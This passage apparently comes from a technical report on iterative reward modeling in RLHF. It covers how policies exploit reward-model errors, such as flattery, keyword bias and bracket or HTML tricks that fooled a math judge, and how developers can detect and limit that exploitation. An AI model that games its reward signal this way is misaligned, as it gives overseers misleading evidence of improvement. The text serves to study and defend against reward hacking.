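The first column shows forgetting, as accuracy on the round 1 comparisons falls from 74% to 60% with later reward models. Replacement could cause a drop like this. Under accumulation, the column should stay fairly level, as it did in Nie and colleagues' data.

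Failure on new outputs appears one cell to the right of the diagonal. The round 1 reward model is 62% accurate on round 2's comparisons, which come from the policy optimized against it. The corresponding figures for the next two reward models are 58% and 53%, so in this example each reward model is less accurate than the last on outputs it helped to produce.

A developer who checked only the diagonal would miss both problems. Each reward model scores between 70% and 74% on held-out data from its own round, and the score falls by only 4 points over the whole run.

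The last column can help separate exploitation from ordinary unfamiliarity. None of the three reward models was trained on round 4's responses, yet the round 1 and round 2 models judge them more accurately (58% and 56%) than the round 3 model does (53%). All three face the same pairs and labels, so the difficulty of the comparisons can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the policy learned to exploit errors specific to the round 3 model. Nie and colleagues' real figures don't show this pattern, since the newest reward model did about as well as the older ones or better on each new batch. But their test was weaker because the responses came from a pool of models.

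Small differences in such a table may be noise. With 1,000 comparisons per round and accuracy near 60%, the difference between two rounds has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. The drop from 62% to 53% exceeds this margin, but the drop from 62% to 58% could be chance. Touvron and colleagues held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch, enough for a table like this one, but pooled the batches in their main accuracy results.

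Later comparisons can also be harder. If people prefer one response in each pair with probability 0.7, no reward model can exceed 70% accuracy on average. A developer can estimate this ceiling by having two people label the same pairs. If they agree with probability a, the ceiling is about

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 58% gives a ceiling of 70%. The formula somewhat overstates the ceiling when some pairs are clearer than others.

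Bai and colleagues' reported accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% form one row of such a table. The researchers concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. They also suspected that the quality of their crowdworkers changed during the project, and the smaller amount of online data may have contributed too. The decline doesn't measure failure on unseen outputs, because the final reward model had trained on data from all three stages. Forgetting doesn't explain the decline either, because accuracy was highest on the oldest data.

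A full table can still miss serious errors. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so an exploit that affects 1% of pairs can lower it by at most one percentage point. The table also misses exploits that labelers endorse or that appear in both responses.

### Response diversity

Measuring the variety of the policy's responses can give earlier warning, because it requires no labels. After every round, the developer samples several responses to each prompt in a fixed set and compares the responses to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts isn't enough, because a policy that gives one stock answer per prompt can still look varied.

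One common summary is the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it starts at 3.0 and falls to about 2.0 after five updates and 1.5 after ten. It tracks overall concentration, but rare responses barely affect it. If C disappeared after the tenth update, the effective number would drop only from 1.46 to 1.44, even though the reward model could then have no comparisons that include C.

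Measures based on wording or meaning have a different weakness, which is that ten answers can look diverse because they use different examples and arguments, even if they all flatter the user to the same degree. If the developer suspects a specific exploit, such as flattery, measuring how much it varies among responses to the same prompt is more useful.

Low diversity isn't always a fault, either. A policy that has learned the right answer to an arithmetic question should give it every time.

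### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on different data or from different random seeds tend to disagree where their training data don't determine the score. Rising disagreement on the policy's latest responses therefore suggests that coverage is getting worse. Bai and colleagues' split test applies this idea with two reward models.

The method detects only errors that the reward models don't share. Suppose both overrate a response by 1.0 because of a common error, and the one used in training overrates it by another 0.3. Their scores differ by 0.3, but the score used in training is 1.3 too high. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their two reward models might fail in the same way. Such failures are plausible when reward models start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same group of labelers. Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with fewer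 comparisons, which can make it less accurate than one trained on all the data.

Low disagreement is thus weak evidence of safety, much as a low maximum mean discrepancy was in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

### Fresh labels at high scores

Human labels give more direct evidence, and they are most useful on the responses that the reward model scores highest. The developer can pair these responses with ones from the SFT policy, ask people which they prefer, and compare their answers with the reward model's predictions.

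Suppose the average score gap is 2, which predicts that people will choose the new response about 88% of the time. If they choose it only 65% of the time, the real gap is about 0.6, so the reward model overestimates the improvement by about 1.4. With 200 labels, the 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so even a small sample would be enough to detect the discrepancy.

Evaluations should check calibration as well as accuracy. If two excellent responses differ by 0.2 in score, a perfectly calibrated reward model predicts people's choice only 55% of the time, so low accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model.

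In a similar test, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the online policy from different points in training. The reward model significantly overestimated the policy's progress, but much of the discrepancy came from a mismatch in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote single replies to conversations that other models had produced, whereas crowdworkers chatted with the models they were comparing. The reward model's estimate was closer to the human result when it scored the crowdworkers' conversations. A developer who compares scores from one set of prompts with labels from another may therefore mistake a difference between the prompts for the policy exploiting the reward model.

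Fresh labels miss errors that labelers share, and they don't show whether the reward model would still reward an exploit that the policy no longer uses.

### A fixed archive of past exploits

To detect old exploits, a developer can save examples of each one it finds. Each example would pair a response that uses the exploit with one that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible, like the matched pairs that exposed the keyword bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

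Suppose the archive contains 200 pairs for one exploit. The round 2 reward model prefers the exploit in 140 of them, and retraining lowers that number to 20 in round 3. If the number rises to 90 in round 5, the reward model is losing its correction. This test could reveal the loss before the policy starts using the exploit again, because it doesn't depend on the policy's current responses.

Comparing the archive results with how often the policy uses the exploit can show where the problem lies. If the reward model still prefers the exploit but the policy rarely produces it, the reward model's error is dormant and the exploit could return. If the policy often produces the exploit even though the reward model no longer prefers it, the cause is probably the policy's weights or a refreshed reference policy.

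*Reward Engine* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that use tools. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, rechecks each repair against the cases accumulated so far, and then freezes the reward during use.

An archive contains only exploits that somebody has noticed. A policy may switch to a variant that the saved examples don't resemble. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment illustrated this risk. If the developer also trains the reward model on the archive, a good result may show only that the model has learned those examples. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping some of the examples out of training.

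### Benchmark accuracy and later performance

Testing on public benchmarks takes fewer resources, but the scores don't always predict how useful a reward model will be. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, checks whether they score the better of two responses higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

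*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench, with newly collected human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the researchers report that its scores correlate highly with how well reward models do in actual use.

Some of the 20-point difference may come from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, math, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, each case has one good response and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. A reward model that picks the right response in 80% of pairs would beat all three alternatives only about 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to coincide, so the drop from 80% would be smaller.

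A high correlation means that reward models with better scores usually perform better, which helps a developer choose one before training starts. The correlation doesn't guarantee that the best-scoring model will give the best policy, and experience with the original RewardBench suggests that the relationship can change as reward models improve.

The correlation also provides little evidence about successive versions of one reward model in a loop. The benchmark's responses came from various language models and are fixed, while the policy keeps moving towards whatever the current reward model overrates. A benchmark would add one more fixed column to the cross-round table. A falling score could reveal forgetting, but the score could also hold steady while the reward model gets worse at judging the policy's newest outputs.

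## Ways to widen the data or limit exploitation

A developer can change how the reward model uses its existing comparisons, which new comparisons it learns from, or how the policy optimizes the resulting score. These remedies can be combined with the data retention and policy restarts that Wolf and colleagues tested, and with foresighted policy optimization. Most need no extra labels, but researchers have tested few of them in a loop that keeps collecting new comparisons.

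### Reweighting old comparisons

After a round of optimization, the old comparisons no longer match what the policy produces, but some of them still resemble its current responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes giving those comparisons more weight and retraining the reward model without any new labels. The weight of a comparison is the probability that the current policy π would produce both responses, divided by the probability that the SFT policy would:

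w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π_SFT(y₁|x) · π_SFT(y₂|x)]

The reward model is then trained to minimize the average of w times the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data, this gives the same fit as training on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses.

Suppose the SFT policy writes 90% short answers and 10% long ones, while the current policy writes 30% short and 70% long.

| Pair | Share of the old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
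|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 81% | 0.11 | 9% |
| One of each | 18% | 2.33 | 42% |
| Two long answers | 1% | 49 | 49% |

The weighted shares exactly match those the current policy would produce. But in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, about ten pairs now carry half of the weight. Because the average squared weight is 25, the weighted data are only about as informative as 40 equally weighted comparisons. The paper's bound on estimation error is proportional to the largest possible weight, which is 49 here.

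In the earlier example with three answer lengths, full reweighting towards the optimized policy changes the score for each step up in length from 0.885 to −0.885. Retraining on new comparisons made the same change, and both methods have the side effect of overrating short answers. The risk with reweighting is that, with 1,000 comparisons, the correction depends on about ten pairs of medium and long answers.

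In the language-model experiments, a gold model labeled 278,496 pairs of SFT responses once. The researchers retrained the reward model on these pairs after every 100,000 training samples, with new weights each time. They also moved the KL reference to the latest policy. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
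|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three stages took 653 minutes with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 549 for ordinary RLHF. In a single longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

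It's less clear that the weights caused these gains. To limit variance, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. The resulting weights were at most about 1.002, and a comparison with a raw weight of e^−100 still kept about 90% of its normal influence. Increasing the exponent to as much as 0.03, which would cut that comparison's influence to about 5%, didn't consistently change the results.

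As described earlier, moving only the reference policy had already raised the win rate to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, but these were single runs, and win rates varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds. The retrained reward model may also have helped because its random errors differed from those of the first. Retraining it with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include such a run.

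Reweighting also can't add responses that are missing from the dataset. A language model gives every response some probability, so the weight always exists in theory. But if the SFT policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, there is about a 57% chance that none of the 557,000 responses in this dataset contains it. Reweighting would then have no comparison containing the exploit to give more weight to, even if the policy later used it in every answer.

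If a policy has learned a universal exploit, reweighting old pairs to match that policy removes most of the contrast between responses with and without the exploit. If 10% of SFT responses contain the exploit, 18% of the old pairs have it in only one response. Reweighting towards a policy that uses it 99% of the time reduces those pairs to 2% of the total weight, the same share they would have in fresh on-policy data.

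### Treating each policy update as an improvement

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* retrains the reward model on new responses but replaces human labels with an assumption. If optimization has improved the policy, its new response to a prompt should usually be better than its old one. One pass works as follows:

1. The reward model ranks five responses to each prompt, and the policy trains with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses.
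2. The developer keeps the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy according to the reward model. If its win rate is below 60%, training stops.
3. The old and new policies each answer a separate set of prompts, and the new policy's response counts as preferred.
4. The developer drops pairs in which the reward model scores the old response higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
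5. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs together with earlier preference data.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model of the same size, with about 60,000 prompts. Two policy updates, with a reward-model update in between, raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% after three policy updates. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The retrained reward model also gave better results when the researchers used it to train a different policy, which suggests that it had not merely adapted to the original one.

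The automatic labels are risky when the policy has learned an exploit. Suppose the old policy used it in 10% of responses and the new one uses it in 90%. About 820 of 1,000 pairs will differ in the exploit, which is plenty of contrast. But in 810 of those, the new response has the exploit and is labeled as preferred, regardless of which response people would have chosen. If nothing else separates the responses, the reward model will learn to score the exploit about 4.4 points higher. The filter can't prevent this because it only removes pairs in which the reward model strongly favors the *old* response.

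A test with four policy updates shows that the safeguard can be slow to detect a decline. The AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.9% after three updates, then fell to 40.3% after the fourth. The reward model still scored the fourth policy above the third in 57.7% of comparisons, indicating an improvement. Training stopped because that figure was below the 60% threshold, but it would have continued with a threshold of 50%.

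Human labels on the same pairs would remove the circularity but would cost as much as an ordinary round of comparisons. Some pairs should also differ only in the exploit, so that better content in the new responses doesn't hide it.

### Exploring and choosing what to label

Exploratory sampling collects responses that the current policy rarely produces. The simplest version samples from an older policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, only 4 of the latest 1,000 pairs contained C after ten updates. If the developer draws one response from the original policy in 150 of those pairs, about 50 will contain C. People prefer A to C 80% of the time, but with only four comparisons between them, C had an 18% chance of looking at least as good as A. With 50 comparisons, that chance is about 2 in a million.

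The total number of labels stays the same, but fewer compare A with B. With 850 A-B comparisons instead of 1,000, the margin of error for that pair is about 8% larger, so a modest amount of exploration reduces precision only slightly when the neglected response is easy to sample.

Other methods build exploration into training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* describes XPO and SELM as adding a term to DPO that encourages optimism about responses that might earn a high reward. PILAF (2025) instead changes the sampler, drawing responses from interpolated policies. Exploration can reach responses that the data never covered or no longer cover, provided that the new sampler produces them often enough for people to see. But optimism is risky, because a response that looks promising under uncertainty may be an exploit, which exploration will make more common unless people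 label it soon.

Active sampling generates more pairs than people can label and picks the most informative ones. A common rule is to choose pairs on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues used this rule for their video clips and found that it lowered performance on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that it did no better than random selection for language reward models. They suspected their reward models were too similar, since all started from the same pretrained model. Choosing pairs by disagreement can't find an error that every reward model makes.

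### Searching for bad responses with high scores

Random exploration is a slow way to find a rare exploit. A developer can instead search for responses that the reward model scores highly and ask people about those. Adv-RM (2025) is one method for finding high-scoring bad responses. In its simplest form, such a search needs no special algorithm:

1. Sample many responses and score them all with the reward model, or train a separate policy to maximize the score.
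2. Pair the highest-scoring responses with ordinary good ones, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Add the comparisons to the training data and retrain the reward model.
4. Repeat the search against the new reward model before training the main policy.

Suppose 1 response in 10,000 contains an exploit that the reward model scores above everything else. A random set of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including it. If the developer scores 100,000 responses, about ten will contain the exploit and appear at the top of the ranking. The developer could then find it by labeling the top 50, which would take 50 comparisons instead of thousands, although scoring 100,000 responses takes computing power.

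Ordinary policy optimization performs a similar search, but the policy learns the exploits it finds. If a separate policy does the search, the developer can discard its weights afterwards, which removes one way for exploits to carry over. The main policy then starts training against a reward model already trained on comparisons in which those exploits lose.

The search finds only errors that raise scores. An excellent response that the reward model underrates will never appear near the top, so random or exploratory samples are still needed to find it. The search also works only if labelers recognize the errors it finds.

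Some suspicious high-scoring responses will be unusually good, so a developer who saves labels by assuming they are all bad would train the reward model to penalize good responses. A batch of only extreme responses can also distort a reward model that lacks the capacity to fit both them and ordinary ones. The developer can limit this distortion by mixing regular comparisons into the batch, and can check the result on an archive of exploits held out of training.

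### Combining several reward models

Instead of changing the data, a developer can make it harder for the policy to profit from one reward model's mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of the data. They tested three ways of combining the scores:

- the average
- the lowest score (worst-case optimization)
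- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization)

Suppose all five reward models give a good response a score of 1.2. One scores an exploit at 3.0 and the other four score it at 1.0. The exploit's average is 1.4, so it beats the good response. Its lowest score is 1.0, so it loses under worst-case optimization. A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance, which is 0.64 here. With λ = 0.5 the exploit scores 1.08 and loses, but with λ = 0.1 it scores 1.34 and wins, so a small penalty may not be enough. If all five models scored the exploit at 3.0, it would win under every rule.

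With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, even when they picked from 12,500 responses. Averaging the scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control, because without a KL penalty the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight needed with a single reward model, they prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. Ensembles of four or five performed about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

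These experiments covered only one round. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members sometimes shared the same errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much in a loop that retrains on fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues' four-round study gives only a partial answer, since it combined one reward model from each round. Those models were trained on different responses, so they could score an exploit differently if it became common in a later round. But the earlier models were not trained on the latest responses, so the lowest score may reflect that gap rather than an exploit. A developer could separate the two effects by training several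 reward models in every round, which would take several times the training compute but no extra labels.

### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, start from the idea that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward. Two responses that mean nearly the same thing should have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy scores suggests an error.

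They quantified this with a lower bound. Suppose two similar responses can differ by at most 0.2 in true reward, but the reward model separates them by more than 2. If 10% of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's average Bradley-Terry loss must be at least 0.022 higher than a perfect model's. A policy that avoids such pairs removes this source of error.

The method subtracts a penalty for steepness from the average proxy reward J:

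J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here ∇J is the policy gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the average proxy reward can rise by 1 either up a broad hill of width 1 or up a spike of width 0.1, the slopes are 1 and 10, and their squares are 1 and 100. With γ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 on the hill but 1 on the side of the spike, as much as the policy would gain by reaching the top.

Calculating the gradient of this penalty exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the policy gradient, move the parameters a small distance along it and compute the gradient again with the same responses. They use the difference between the two gradients to work out how to make the slope gentler. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in their math experiments, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

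In their chat experiments on AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano labeled the comparisons and later judged the trained Qwen 2.5 policies against reference answers.

| Regularization | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

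Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, so the table compares the best policies more than how badly each method fails under longer training. When they repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularization had the largest advantage with weaker reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

The effect was larger when a small language model judged answers to grade-school math problems. Without regularization, the policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. From the same starting point, accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. The researchers did not tune either penalty for this task, so a better KL weight might have narrowed the difference.

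They also measured the reward model's loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Strong gradient regularization lowered this loss below its starting value, but a KL penalty and reference resets did not. The policy had apparently moved to responses that the reward model could rank more reliably. However, the loss also falls when the responses in each pair differ more clearly in quality, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the scores are more accurate.

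The theory assumes a policy that outputs continuous numbers with normally distributed noise, not text. It also doesn't cover smooth errors. A reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence creates a long slope instead of a spike, and one that overrates all flattering answers equally creates a wide plateau. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead the policy towards flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they didn't observe this.

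The reward model stayed fixed in all of these experiments. Gradient regularization might improve the next round's data by keeping the policy from producing nonsense, but it doesn't require the responses to be varied. Its effect on the coverage of a retrained reward model is unknown.

### Why a KL penalty may not hold when the reference moves

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference in one round. If the developer updates the reference after each round, the policy can move that far again. At the exact optimum of every round, the policy after k rounds is

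π_k ∝ π_SFT · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / β)

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards used in each round. This is the same policy that a single round would produce with the average of all k rewards and a penalty weight of β/k.

Refreshing the reference policy every round most amplifies the errors that successive reward models share, because those errors compound. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, overrating an exploit by 0.3 multiplies its odds by about 20 in one round and, if the error recurs each time, by about 160,000 in four.

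Four rounds with a weight of 0.4 would apply the same total pressure as one round at 0.1. Alternatively, the developer could start at 0.2 and double the weight each round. The total pressure would then never exceed that of a single round at 0.1, however many rounds followed, but the later rounds would hardly change the policy. The limit applies to good responses as well as exploits, so a safe total may also be too small to correct an earlier mistake.

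The weights that Ackermann and colleagues tried fit this pattern. For their 1-billion-parameter summarization policy, they searched between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. However, the exact solution doesn't fully describe real training, where the path that training takes evidently matters too. Lowering the weight with a fixed reference did not match the results of resets, and neither did gradually reducing it to β/i in stage i, although the formula predicts the same final policy.

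Retraining can also change the penalty's strength by changing the scale of the scores. If the new reward model's score gaps are twice as large, the same β restrains the policy half as much. This could happen when the new comparisons have clearer winners, because minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss then produces larger gaps. A developer should therefore check the spread of scores in each round and measure the policy's distance from the SFT policy as well as from the latest reference.

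### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Part of the loop it changes | Blind spots it can reach | Extra human labels | Evidence over several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | Weights on old comparisons | Errors that a few old comparisons reveal | None | Up to five stages, but no new comparisons |
| Mutual-Taught | New comparisons and their labels | Responses missing from the old data, if the policy has really improved | None | Two rounds, with automatic labels |
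| Exploratory or active sampling | Choice of responses to label | Missing comparisons that the sampler can find | None if it replaces part of the usual batch | Mixed results for active sampling in games and simulated robots |
| Adversarial search | Choice of responses to label | Rare responses with scores that are too high | A small targeted batch | The example above covers one search |
| Reward-model ensembles | Score that the policy optimizes | Errors that the reward models don't share | None | One round with shared data; four rounds with one reward model per round |
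| Gradient regularization | Policy update | Sharp peaks in the score | None | One round |
| KL penalty adjusted for a moving reference | Distance the policy can move | None, but it limits exploitation of all of them | None | Several resets with a fixed reward model |

None of these methods corrects labelers' mistakes. Exploration and adversarial search can show labelers the relevant response, but fixing the label requires clearer instructions, more time to judge, or an outside check such as an answer key. The developer then also has to relabel or remove the old comparisons, which may otherwise outweigh the new ones in training.
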